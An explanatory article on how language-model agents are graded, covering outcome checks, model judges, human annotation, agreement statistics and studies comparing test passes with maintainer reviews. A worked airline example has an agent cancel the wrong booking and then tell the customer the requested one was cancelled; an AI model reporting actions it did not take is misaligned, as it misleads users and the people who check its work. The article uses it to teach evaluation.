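# Evaluating Language-Model Agents with Human Judgement, Automatic Scores, Tool-Use Metrics and Behavioural Similarity

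## What can be graded in an agent's run, and who or what can grade it?

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task over several steps by calling software tools and reading their results. Agents handle customer-service requests, fix bugs in code, research questions on the web and operate ordinary desktop programs. Evaluating an agent means judging how well it does this work, usually by giving it a set of test tasks and grading every attempt. Developers use the grades to choose between versions of an agent, and companies use them to decide whether to let one serve real customers.

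Earlier tests of language models needed little more than a question, an answer and a key. An agent's run gives evaluators more to grade because the agent also changes things. It may refund a payment or delete a file, and its final message may not describe what happened. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Agent Evaluation*, an introductory guide from ICLR Blogposts, separates output (the text a model writes) from outcome (whether the goal was achieved in the world). *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, a survey by Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025), divides the field into what to evaluate and how to evaluate it.

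### Agents, tool calls and trajectories

The shortest definition of an agent comes from Hannah Moran of the AI company Anthropic, whom the software developer Willison (2025) quoted from a workshop: "models using tools in a loop". The tools are ordinary software, such as a database query, a web search or a command that sends an email. The model cannot run any of them itself. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, the developer supplies a list of tools with a description of the inputs that each one takes, and the model writes a structured request consisting of a tool's name and its arguments. That request is a tool call, and it looks something like this:

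`get_booking({"booking_id": "B-4417"})`

A surrounding program, which engineers call a harness or scaffold, picks up the request, runs the tool and puts the result back into the conversation. The model then makes another call or writes a final reply, which ends the loop. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a test of "an agent" is always a test of the model and the harness together.

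A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from start to finish; some papers call it a trial, episode or rollout. The trajectory, or transcript, is the ordered record of the run's messages, tool calls and tool results. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) sort an agent's actions into reading (fetching information without changing anything), writing (changing stored data) and communicating (sending messages to the user). Only writing changes the database, so a grader that checks just the final database can't tell what the agent read or said.

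### One run at an airline

Suppose a customer asks an airline's support agent to cancel booking B-4417, which she bought this morning. The airline's policy allows any cancellation within 24 hours of purchase, so the agent should cancel it. She also holds B-4471, an economy ticket for a different trip, which she bought a month ago without insurance and which cannot be cancelled under the policy.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a set of test tasks with tools and rules much like these, in which a second language model plays the customer. The agent in the example makes four calls.

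| Step | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `find_user` with the customer's name | Her profile, listing B-4417 and B-4471 |
| 2 | `search_flights` for the same route | A list of flights that she did not ask for |
| 3 | `get_booking` with B-4417 | Economy, bought this morning |
| 4 | `cancel_booking` with B-4471 | Status: cancelled |

Before the last call, the agent asks her to confirm that she wants to cancel B-4417, and she says yes. After the call, it tells her that B-4417 is cancelled and the refund is on its way. No error appears. The cancellation tool in Yao and colleagues' airline does not check eligibility either; under the policy document, that is the agent's job.

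The final outcome is the state of the world when the run ends. In Anthropic's example, an agent says it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. In the run discussed here, the outcome is wrong because B-4417 still exists and B-4471 is gone.

The process is the series of steps that led to the outcome. Steps 1 and 3 were right, step 2 was unnecessary, and step 4 used the right tool with the wrong argument. A developer can act on this, since the agent evidently understood the request and then swapped two digits. The outcome grade alone would have been the same "fail" if the agent had refused to cancel anything. However, Anthropic warns against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid routes that a test's designers did not foresee. An agent that opened both bookings before cancelling one would have taken a longer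 path but might well have avoided the mistake.

Compliance with rules is another thing to grade separately. The agent obeyed one rule by asking for confirmation and broke another by cancelling a ticket that the policy protects. In a different run, the agent could cancel B-4417 correctly without asking the customer to confirm, which would leave the database correct but violate the policy. Yao and colleagues concede that their own scoring has this gap, since an agent could process a return without the confirmation that the policy demands and still pass.

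*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in banking. Two agents file identical disputes over an unauthorised transaction, but only one gives the customer a notice that US regulation requires in that case. Because the final records match, *CXBench* gives each run two yes-or-no verdicts, one for outcome and one for process, and counts compliance with rules as part of process. This is reasonable, but one might still grade compliance separately, because the needless flight search was poor process and broke no rule.

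What the agent tells the customer also belongs here, and it is easy to miss. An ordinary trajectory log, as Cao and colleagues point out, records which tools the agent called and with which arguments. It does not mark whether the agent's statements were true. They propose four comparisons:

- the agent's actions against the policy;
- its statements about the policy against the policy's text;
- its claims about what it did against the calls it made;
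- the data it reported against the data that the tools returned.

The message announcing that B-4417 is cancelled fails the third of these, because no call cancelled B-4417.

Resource use is the easiest thing to measure. A program can count turns, seconds, tool calls and tokens (the chunks of text by which providers bill) from the log. In the example, `search_flights` adds one call, a little delay and a list of flights that the model must read. Deciding whether a call was redundant takes judgement, and Cao and colleagues leave that to a language model. *AgentLens* (2026) divides the grading of coding agents in a similar way. Programs log cost, delay and the reason a run stopped, while language models give separate scores for the end result, obedience to instructions and the quality of the tool calls.

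### The graders and what each has to go on

An outcome check is a fixed program that decides success from the final result. For a coding agent it is usually a set of unit tests, small programs that run the new code and compare its behaviour with what the task demands. For the airline agent it is a comparison of two databases, the one that the agent left behind and the correct one. Somebody has to work out the correct one beforehand. Yao and colleagues write the simulated customer's instructions so that the policy permits only one final database, and then compute

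r = r_action × r_output

where r_action is 1 if the final database matches the correct one, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain every fact that the customer needed. Either factor at 0 fails the run. Extra reading calls have no effect on r, so the needless flight search is invisible to this check.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor to that benchmark, has five criteria, and the writer of each task chooses which to use. Two are the database comparison and the required facts. A third tests particular conditions in the final state, for example that a customer's phone service is connected. The other two grade the trajectory: one tests whether a plain-language statement about the conversation is true, such as that the agent diagnosed the cause of the problem, and the other tests whether the trajectory contains every call in a prescribed solution.

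When an agent works for real customers, there is usually no correct database to compare with, so companies use a model judge, a language model prompted to grade a run. A typical judge prompt, from *AJ-Bench* (2026), contains the task instruction and the trajectory, with instructions to read neutrally, look for errors, and give an explanation followed by a verdict of TRUE or FALSE. It includes no correct answer or policy document. A judge with that prompt could catch the mismatch between B-4417 and B-4471 by reading closely, but it could not determine that the policy protects B-4471.

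The third grader is a person, who reads the run and gives a verdict, called a human label, under written criteria. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), two annotators received the airline's or shop's policy, the customer's situation, the full transcript, and the data-changing calls with their results for each run. Im withheld the correct final state, the model's name and every automatic verdict, so that the labels would not depend on the graders they were meant to test. The annotators answered three questions about each run: whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it respected the policy, and whether it was right to change the data or leave them alone. The three answers can differ for a single run.

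Im classifies graders by the information available to them, and a simplified version of that scheme is worth keeping at hand.

| Grader | Correct final state | Trajectory | Policy document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome check | Yes | At most parts of it, such as required facts in messages | No |
| Model judge, basic prompt | No | Yes | No |
| Model judge, policy added | No | Yes | Yes |
| Person, as in Im's study | No | Yes | Yes |

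Whoever sets up the evaluation chooses what a model judge sees. Cao and colleagues, for instance, give their judge the policy and the task's correct answer as well as the transcript. Readers therefore learn little from the phrase "we used a model judge" unless they also know what the prompt contained.

Anthropic describes the trade-offs between three kinds of grader. Programs are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they reject valid solutions that do not fit the expected pattern. Model judges can grade open-ended work, but they cost more than programs, can give different verdicts on the same work, and need calibration against people. People are slow and expensive, but their verdicts serve as the standard for the other two.

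### Counting a grader's mistakes

If human labels are the standard, a grader can make two kinds of error. A false pass is a run that the grader passes but a person labelled as a fail, and a false fail is the reverse. In an invented example, a person and a model judge grade the same 100 runs.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person passes | 54 | 6 (false fails) | 60 |
| Person fails | 18 (false passes) | 22 | 40 |
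| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

The two graders agree on 54 + 22 = 76 runs. Precision is the share of the judge's passes that deserved it: 54/72, or 0.75. Recall is the share of the truly successful runs that the judge passed: 54/60, or 0.90. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which comes to about 0.82 here. The harmonic mean sits close to the lower of its two inputs when they are far apart, so a judge cannot earn a high F1 by passing nearly everything unless most of the runs really were successes.

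All three numbers depend on which verdict is the target, and they look respectable above because the target was success. If the target is failure, the relevant figure is the share of failed runs the judge caught, which in the same table is 22/40, or 0.55.

The errors also distort the agent's reported success rate. The judge passed 72% of runs and the person passed 60%, and the 12-point gap is the 18 false passes minus the 6 false fails. Matching success rates would be only weak evidence that the individual verdicts are correct, because opposite errors cancel out. If the judge had made 18 mistakes of each kind, the two rates would have been the same even though the judge was wrong about 36 runs.

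Papers use these terms differently. A false-pass rate can be a share of all runs (18% here) or of only the runs that the person failed (45%). Im's rates are shares of all runs. Yu and colleagues use "false-pass" for a run with a correct outcome but a faulty process, rather than for a grader's error as defined above.

### Reliability and validity

A grader is reliable if it gives the same verdict when it grades the same run again, and valid if its verdict tracks what it is meant to measure. Im takes this distinction from psychological measurement theory, where the second property is called construct validity.

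An outcome check is very reliable because the same program applied to the same database gives the same answer every time, but that answer can still be wrong. Anthropic mentions a grader that marked 96.12 as incorrect because the key held 96.124991…, an error that repeating the check would not have exposed. Reliability is also easy to test by running the judge twice and comparing the results. Testing validity requires an outside standard, which in practice means human judgement, and people disagree with each other too. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between raters, subtracts the agreement expected by chance.

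Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, split the validity of a model judge into two conditions. The judge must keep its verdict when an edit leaves the quality being judged unchanged, and must change it when a minimal edit alters that quality. In the airline run, a more courteous closing message should not change the verdict on whether the agent cancelled the right booking, but correcting B-4471 to B-4417 in step 4 should turn a fail into a pass. Chen and colleagues prove that the two conditions are independent. For example, a judge that passes every run always meets the first condition but never the second.

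An agent's consistency is separate from its grader's, though people often call both "reliability". Language models produce text partly by chance, so the same agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. Yao and colleagues measure this with pass^k, the chance that all k runs at a task succeed. In Anthropic's illustration, an agent that succeeds 75% of the time succeeds on three runs in a row about 42% of the time (0.75³ ≈ 0.42). An erratic grader can make a steady agent look erratic, so evaluators need to check the grader's repeatability first.

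Trajectories also provide scores that don't measure whether the agent succeeded. A tool-use metric scores the agent's tool calls, based on which tools it chose, their arguments and order, and how many calls were unnecessary. Behavioural similarity measures how alike two trajectories or two agents' habits are, whether or not either agent succeeded.

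## How far do people agree when they grade agents?

If human labels are the standard for every other grader, it matters how often two people give the same run the same label. Published figures range from near-perfect agreement to not much better than chance. Much of this spread comes from the question annotators answered and how researchers organised the labelling. Some of it comes from the usual statistic for agreement, which also varies for reasons unrelated to how carefully people read.

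### How researchers produce a human label

Annotators need written criteria because everyday words are too vague. For example, "repeating itself" describes both an agent that is stuck and one that checks every minute whether a download has finished. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), a study of agents on reasoning and coding problems, annotators worked from definitions of 17 types of error. One of these, a "repetitive cycle", requires the agent to repeat the same reasoning, query or action without new evidence, a meaningful change of input, or progress. Annotators have to compare at least two cycles, and they do not count justified retries or appropriate polling, such as the download check.

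Annotators need a separate question for each quality they grade. If one annotator gives the airline agent from the previous section 2 out of 5 and another gives it 3, nobody can tell whether they disagree about the wrong cancellation or the needless flight search. Im's three questions avoid this problem, and a run passes overall only if all three answers are yes.

Two people then label the same runs without consulting each other. In Im's study, they were Im and a product manager at the same organisation who had no part in designing the methods. Im lists the shared employer as a threat to validity. This is reasonable, since colleagues may interpret a vague rule the same way when a stranger would not.

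Im withheld the automatic verdicts, which is an example of blinding. Blinding takes a lot of work on long runs. *Failure as a Process* (2026) covers 1,794 runs of coding agents, with more than 63,000 steps in total. The model Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, and two people independently checked the evidence and finalised the labels for each failed run. Their kappa, the statistic explained below, was between 0.78 and 0.94. This is high, but both people started from the same draft, which may account for some of their agreement.

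In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), two annotators judged each of 106 runs without seeing the automatic verifier's output, then saw its verdict and said whether they agreed. This design helps separate their independent judgements from their responses to the verdict.

In a separate exercise in *AlphaDiana*, three people sorted steps by function, such as planning, tool use or verification, with and without seeing a model's suggested labels. When the labels were hidden, pairs of people agreed on 63.2% of steps on average, and people agreed with the model on 76.0%. When the labels were visible, the figures were 67.7% and 67.2%. Seeing the labels therefore did not increase people's agreement with the model, but this is a weak test because the two phases used different steps.

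In the last stage, adjudication, the annotators go through their disagreements and settle on a final label. Im's two annotators differed on at least one question in 62 of 120 runs. They resolved these disagreements in a meeting, wrote a justification for each adjudicated label, and kept the original labels. Researchers need the originals because agreement has to be measured on labels given before any discussion.

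### Cohen's kappa and the base rate

Raw agreement is the share of runs on which two annotators gave the same label. Its weakness is that two people who hand out labels at random also agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_c) / (1 − p_c)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_c is the agreement expected if each annotator kept their own pass rate but chose which runs to pass at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement equal to chance, and negative for agreement below chance.

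Suppose annotators A and B label two sets of 100 runs. About half of the runs pass in one set, and nearly all pass in the other.

| | Balanced set | Mostly passes |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass the run | 45 | 82 |
| Both fail the run | 40 | 3 |
| Only A passes it | 8 | 8 |
| Only B passes it | 7 | 7 |
| Raw agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Chance agreement | 50.1% | 81.2% |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.20 |

In the balanced set, A passes 53 runs and B passes 52:

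p_c = 0.53 × 0.52 + 0.47 × 0.48 ≈ 0.501

κ = (0.85 − 0.501) / (1 − 0.501) ≈ 0.70

In the other set, A passes 90 and B passes 89:

p_c = 0.90 × 0.89 + 0.10 × 0.11 = 0.812

κ = (0.85 − 0.812) / (1 − 0.812) ≈ 0.20

The annotators disagree on 15 runs in each set. But in the set where nearly every run passes, two people could agree on 81 out of 100 runs by chance. That leaves 19 points of possible agreement above chance, and A and B achieve about 4 of them. At least one annotator failed 18 runs in this set, but both failed only 3 of them.

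The effect also appears in real data. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, describe two veterinary examiners who judged whether each of 60 dogs was fit to breed, based on its left eye. They agreed on 53 dogs, but kappa was 0.18 because nearly every dog passed. When Kowalska and colleagues altered the data to make passes and fails about equal but kept the seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

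Studies of agents often run into this problem because each type of error tends to be rare. In *AlphaDiana*, the two annotators who labelled error types agreed on 86.8% of 714 yes-or-no decisions, with a kappa of 0.472. In *LocalLSTC* (2026), a study of agents that operate graphical interfaces, a label for "other" problems applied to about a tenth of 185 runs. Annotators agreed on that label 90.3% of the time, and kappa was also 0.472. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), two people agreed on 27 of 30 runs, with a kappa of 0.52.

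*RideWay* (2026) shows the opposite pattern. Two blinded annotators judged tool use in 23 pairs and agreed on only 78.3% of them, but their kappa was 0.658. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 37%. That is too low for a yes-or-no question at this level of agreement, so the annotators must have had at least three possible answers, which makes agreeing by chance less likely. A ranking of these studies by kappa alone would reflect their base rates and answer formats as much as their annotators.

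Some statisticians think kappa is simply too harsh. As *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* puts the objection, two raters may give most cases the same label because they correctly recognise that most cases deserve it, and kappa gives them no credit for this expertise. The complaint is fair, but the low number still carries a warning if the purpose of the labels is to find failures. Calculating agreement for each verdict separately makes the warning visible:

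agreement on a verdict = 2a / (2a + b + c)

where a is the number of runs to which both annotators gave that verdict and b + c is the number of disagreements. In the set with mostly passes, agreement is 0.92 on passes and 0.29 on fails. In the balanced set it is 0.86 and 0.84. An adjusted version of kappa that ignores base rates, 2 × p_o − 1, comes to 0.70 for both sets and hides the difference altogether.

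The four counts are more useful than any of these summaries. Kowalska and colleagues also caution against labelling kappa values "fair" or "good", because the cut-offs for these labels are somewhat arbitrary.

### OSWorld-Pro: people and a model judge on the same steps

For *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 67,264 human labels on agents that operate desktop computers. The 305 tasks are long. In one, the agent has to produce a spreadsheet of quarterly figures, a written report that draws on it, and a presentation that includes its chart. The tasks have 9.2 subgoals on average, and the agent has to complete the earlier ones before it can attempt the later ones. The average run has 55 steps, most of them clicks and keystrokes.

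For every step, the annotator answers four questions in a fixed order: which subgoal the step targets, whether that subgoal is feasible in this environment, whether the step makes progress towards it, and whether the step completes it. In the guidelines' example, a click on "New Slide" targets the subgoal of creating a slide, and it counts as progress if it creates the slide or otherwise advances its creation. The guidelines also give rules for cases on which annotators would otherwise disagree. For example, checking finished work generally does not count as progress, and a substitute for a missing file makes a subgoal feasible only if it is a valid replacement.

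Annotators spent 5 to 20 hours on each task, and the whole project took more than 5,000 person-hours. They were barred from using language models. At first, experienced reviewers commented on the annotators' labels, but the runs were so long that reviewers struggled to give thorough feedback. Wang and colleagues then required each reviewer to label the run before seeing the annotator's work. If their labels differed on more than 5% of steps, the task went back for rework.

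The kappas below compare the annotators' labels with the reviewers' blind labels. The scores are macro-F1, which averages the F1 for each possible answer so that a rare "no" counts as much as a common "yes". The judge is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum reasoning effort, the best of the judges Wang and colleagues tried.

| Question about the step | Share of "yes" | Kappa between people | People's score | Best judge's score |
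|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal does it target? | n/a | 0.987 | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 84.7% | 0.847 | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Does it make progress? | 59.8% | 0.869 | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 10.6% | 0.940 | 97.6 | 94.3 |

People agreed strongly on all four questions. Kappa for completion was 0.940, even though only about a tenth of steps complete anything. Each disagreement lowers kappa more when a label is rare, but kappa can still be high if the criterion is clear. If both graders said "yes" at the rates in the table, they disagreed on roughly 1% of steps about completion, 4% about feasibility and 6% about progress. They therefore probably disagreed more often about progress than about feasibility, although feasibility has the lower kappa.

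These kappas are somewhat weaker evidence of agreement than they appear. When graders mark a subgoal infeasible, the rules require them to answer "no" for progress and completion too, so one shared answer can produce three agreements. Steps in the same run also resemble each other, as a dog's two eyes do. Kowalska and colleagues warn that ignoring such clusters makes results look more precise than they are.

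The judge received a whole run in one request, with every screenshot, action and piece of recorded reasoning, and answered the four questions for each step. Wang and colleagues estimate that judging the full set cost about $250. The judge did nearly as well as people at identifying which subgoal a step targeted and whether the step completed it. The completion score slightly overstates the judge's accuracy because it includes only steps where the judge answered the earlier questions correctly. However, on a measure without that restriction, the judge got the final status of 94.1% of subgoals right, compared with 95.6% for people.

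The judge did much worse on feasibility and progress. Wang and colleagues suspect that these questions are more subjective. A menu option may seem not to exist until someone opens the right submenu, and people can reasonably disagree about whether an edit that adds both a feature and a bug is progress. People also agreed less on these two questions, but subjectivity can't explain most of the judge's shortfall, because on feasibility people fell about 8 points short of a perfect score and the judge fell 38 short.

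Part of the problem is that the judge labelled the subgoal infeasible too rarely, on 5.1% of steps compared with 15.3% for people. It can therefore have caught at most about a third of the cases people labelled infeasible. More reasoning made this worse. With reasoning switched off, the same model used that label on 9.7% of steps and scored 67.5.

The prompt may also contribute to the gap. The judge must decide whether the subgoal is feasible, being progressed towards and completed, but its final prompt has no rules for deciding any of these, whereas the annotators had pages of definitions. It is unclear whether giving the judge the same guidelines would close the gap, but this would be fairly easy to test.

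The benchmark's overall scores count completed subgoals, which the judge recognises well, and use human labels to exclude infeasible ones. Finer figures, such as the share of an agent's clicks that make progress, depend on a label that the judge assigns poorly. The gap between 39.0% for the model Minimax M3 and 92.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 is so large that it is probably real, but a gap of two or three points might not be.

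### When more than one verdict is defensible

So far, each question has had one right answer that a careful person could find. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies items for which a single rater might consider several answers correct. The paper attributes this indeterminacy to missing context (ambiguity) and to an incomplete definition of the quality being rated (vagueness).

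The airline's 24-hour rule can produce both vagueness and ambiguity. Suppose a customer asks to cancel her ticket 23 hours and 55 minutes after buying it, and the agent cancels it ten minutes later. If the policy does not specify whether the request or the cancellation must fall within 24 hours, the rule is vague, and a careful annotator could defend either verdict. If the policy is explicit but the transcript has no timestamps, the case is ambiguous.

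Most studies use forced choice, in which the annotator must pick one answer. The alternative is a response set, in which the annotator marks every answer that could reasonably apply. Forced choice loses information. In a hypothetical example, there are two groups of annotators, and in each group 70% pass a run and 30% fail it.

- In the divided group, 70% think that only a pass is defensible and 30% think that only a fail is.
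- In the undecided group, 40% think that only a pass is defensible. The other 60% accept both verdicts and, when forced, split evenly between them.

The forced answers are identical, although nobody in the undecided group thinks a pass is wrong. Guerdan and colleagues prove that researchers cannot recover response sets from forced answers unless the instructions specify how raters should choose when several answers seem right.

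This matters when validating a model judge. Under forced choice with a majority vote, a judge that accepts only "pass" as defensible matches both groups perfectly. Guerdan and colleagues instead compare response sets by recording how often each answer appears in them and summing the squared differences between judge and people. The judge's figures are 1.00 for pass and 0.00 for fail. The divided group's are 0.70 and 0.30, which gives an error of 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. The undecided group's are 1.00 and 0.60, which gives 0.6² = 0.36. The error is twice as large for the undecided group because most of its members would also accept a fail, while the judge accepts only a pass. A company that screens agents for safety might care about this a good deal, since it may want to block any run that a reasonable person could fail.

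Guerdan and colleagues tested eight commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks, including the toxicity of comments and the factual consistency of summaries. On toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh when the judges were scored by forced choice. Mistral Small ranked first when they were scored against response sets, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions were 30% less consistent with people's. The judges differed in how they chose when two answers seemed right, and forced choice gave higher scores to judges that happened to choose as people did.

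The size of that effect is uncertain for agents. None of the 11 tasks involved grading an agent's run, and a model estimated the human response sets under a range of assumptions because the existing datasets contained only forced-choice answers. But the logical point does not depend on those assumptions and applies to any pass-or-fail label.

The simplest remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell annotators to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. Where that is impossible, Guerdan and colleagues recommend collecting response sets, in which annotators select every answer they consider reasonable, though this may take them more effort. For existing data, collecting both a single answer and a response set for 100 additional items worked almost as well in their experiments as collecting response sets for every item.

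### Is a disagreement an error or an unclear criterion?

Annotators can settle many disagreements by rechecking the log. An annotator who passed the original airline run because the closing message sounded right will change the label on seeing B-4471 in the fourth call. Adjudication is the right way to fix such errors. In the 24-hour case, both annotators can accept every fact in the log and still disagree about what the rule means, so someone has to either decide how to interpret it or keep both labels.

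Rewriting a criterion can raise raw agreement without raising agreement beyond chance. In Im's study, agreement on policy compliance rose from 65% to 74% after the annotators narrowed the question, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, stayed at 0.306. A narrower question may also be easier to agree on because it leaves out something that mattered.

The annotators in *LocalLSTC* read the same 185 runs for every label, but they agreed more on loops (kappa 0.792) than on the catch-all "other" (kappa 0.472). The vagueness of "other" is a more likely explanation than carelessness, which should have affected both labels. Different base rates may also account for part of the gap.

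A model judge's disagreement with people is much weaker evidence that a criterion is unclear than disagreement between people is. In *PROBE* (2026), two annotators labelled 208 cases for violations of four written policies and disagreed on one. The model judge flagged 77% of the cases as violations, and its agreement with people was near chance. Both annotators also wrote the paper, so they may have shared an understanding that the policy text left out. Even so, their near-complete agreement is evidence against the paper's description of such policies as "inherently subjective".

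When annotators disagree, a model judge's score depends on which annotators the researchers hired. In *AlphaDiana*, the same model agreed with one annotator on 84.5% of decisions about error types and with the other on 91.5%. Its average of 88.0% was slightly above the 86.8% agreement between the two annotators, which is a good result for the judge. But a study with a single annotator could have made the judge look several points better or worse by chance.

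Adjudication can conceal this problem because it leaves only one answer per question. Im's final reference set has a yes or no for every question, including on runs where the annotators first disagreed. A judge that sides with the overruled annotator is marked wrong, whether that annotator misread the log or held a defensible view. Im published the labels from before adjudication, so other researchers can check a judge separately on the runs where both annotators initially agreed.

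## What do people see that automatic tests miss, and the reverse?

Researchers who compare outcome checks with human labels find errors in both directions. People reject many of the coding patches that pass the tests, and the checks fail many of the web-task runs that people count as successes. An outcome check can still look more trustworthy than two annotators who disagree, because it gives a single verdict.

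### Patches that pass the tests but that maintainers reject

The best evidence on false passes comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives a description of a problem and the unfixed code, and writes a patch. Two groups of tests that the agent never sees then check the patch. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Tests in the second group already pass and should keep passing, which shows that the patch has not broken anything those tests cover. In a real project, the author would submit the patch as a pull request, and a maintainer (someone responsible for the project) would read it and either merge it or ask for changes.

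In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published a comparison of the two standards. Four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests. These covered 95 of the benchmark's problems and came from five models dating from mid-2024 to late 2025. The maintainers worked in GitHub as usual, and METR did not tell them who or what had written each patch. METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents.

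Maintainers can be strict, so METR mixed in 47 patches that people had written and the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with a raw merge rate of 34% scores 50%. After this adjustment, merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the tests' pass rates, compared with 34.9 points before it. These gaps imply that the tests passed about 58% of the agents' patches and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

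The adjustment is based on only 47 patches, and METR's error bars don't include the uncertainty from such a small sample. The true baseline could plausibly be from about 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between roughly 16 and 30 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the merged patches, which would have raised the baseline and made the agents look worse by comparison. Neither problem seems large enough to remove the gap.

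Maintainers rejected patches for reasons ranging from poor style to failure to solve the problem, and the mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but the maintainers also found more test-passing patches with faults in their core function. Claude Opus 4's patches had about the same merge rate as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but more of its failures were due to code quality alone. This difference matters in practice because a developer who needs a throwaway script can accept clumsy code but not a bug that the tests missed.

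The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so we can't tell whether pytest's larger gap comes from higher project standards or a stricter reviewer.

METR does not claim that the agents lack the ability to write mergeable code. They had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would revise the patch after the first review, and better prompting might fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better. The study also found some evidence that merge rates rose more slowly than test scores, but the difference is not statistically significant when the sample includes only the models that led the field at their release.

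In METR's *Research Update*, a smaller pilot from August 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 submissions and found that none was usable as it stood. However, 11 of the 15 had also failed the tests, so only four were false passes. One of the four had a fault in its core function, three had poor documentation, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. The March study did not count inadequate tests against a submission, which may partly explain why its results were better.

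Unlike the larger study, the pilot estimates how much work the agents left for people. METR estimated that repairs would take an average of 42 minutes across all 15 submissions and 26 minutes for the four that passed the tests, on tasks that had taken the original developers 1.3 hours on average. These are rough guesses by people who do not maintain the projects. If they are about right, a patch that passes the tests saves considerable work even when a maintainer would send it back for changes.

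In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) apply a similar standard to newer agents. They work at Cognition, which sells a coding agent. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote 150 tasks and the criteria for merging a solution. A patch that fails any essential criterion scores zero. At the launch in June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the hardest 50 tasks. The study does not replicate METR's, because programs and language models apply the criteria and no maintainer reads each patch. Without a tests-only score for the same patches, a low score could simply mean that the tasks are hard.

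One task shows what a test of behaviour can't detect. The agent has to write a single function for printing warnings and use it everywhere in the program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but sent the rest straight to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if a developer later changes where the function sends warnings, the message will split in two. The maintainer's criteria rule this out.

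### Successful runs that the check fails

The best evidence on false fails comes from web agents. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,302 runs by agents built on four models, on tasks from five benchmarks. Six experts labelled the runs, recording whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it took unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and whether it kept repeating the same actions. A second annotator relabelled one subset and agreed on whether the agent had succeeded in 89.3% of cases.

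The benchmarks' own rule-based checks had a precision of 83.8% and a recall of 55.9% when measured against the experts' judgements. The experts usually agreed when a check passed a run, but the checks failed 44% of the runs that the experts considered successful. In one task, the user asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent might correctly reply that the closest park to Portland is Acadia National Park, but the check would fail this reply because it accepts only the words "Acadia National Park" with nothing added.

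Such errors would be easier to live with if they cost every agent the same share of its successes. They do not, as the overall success rates show. (The judge in the last column is GPT-4o, which also powers one of the agents.)

| Model behind the agent | Experts | Rule-based checks | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.0% | 20.4% | 38.0% |
| GPT-4o | 31.3% | 16.3% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 22.3% | 19.5% | 31.7% |
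| Llama 3.3 | 17.0% | 13.3% | 17.5% |

The checks roughly halved GPT-4o's success rate but lowered Qwen2.5-VL's by only about an eighth. Qwen2.5-VL therefore ranks above GPT-4o on the checks, although the experts scored it nine points lower. This may be because exact matching favours agents that give terse answers.

The experts were probably too lenient in places. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* re-examined 30 of the runs they had labelled as successes and judged eight to be failures under its own guidelines. If the same share of all the experts' successes were failures, and the checks had correctly failed every one of those runs, the checks' recall would be about 76% instead of 56%. Even under this assumption, which is the most favourable to the checks, they would still fail almost a quarter of the successful runs.

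Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, re-examined 150 runs that benchmarks had scored as fails, 93 of them from Lù and colleagues' collection and the rest from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. Two language models labelled every run, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed. In 10.7% of the 150 runs, the agent had succeeded. In another 4.7%, the task was broken. For example, one task was to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery.

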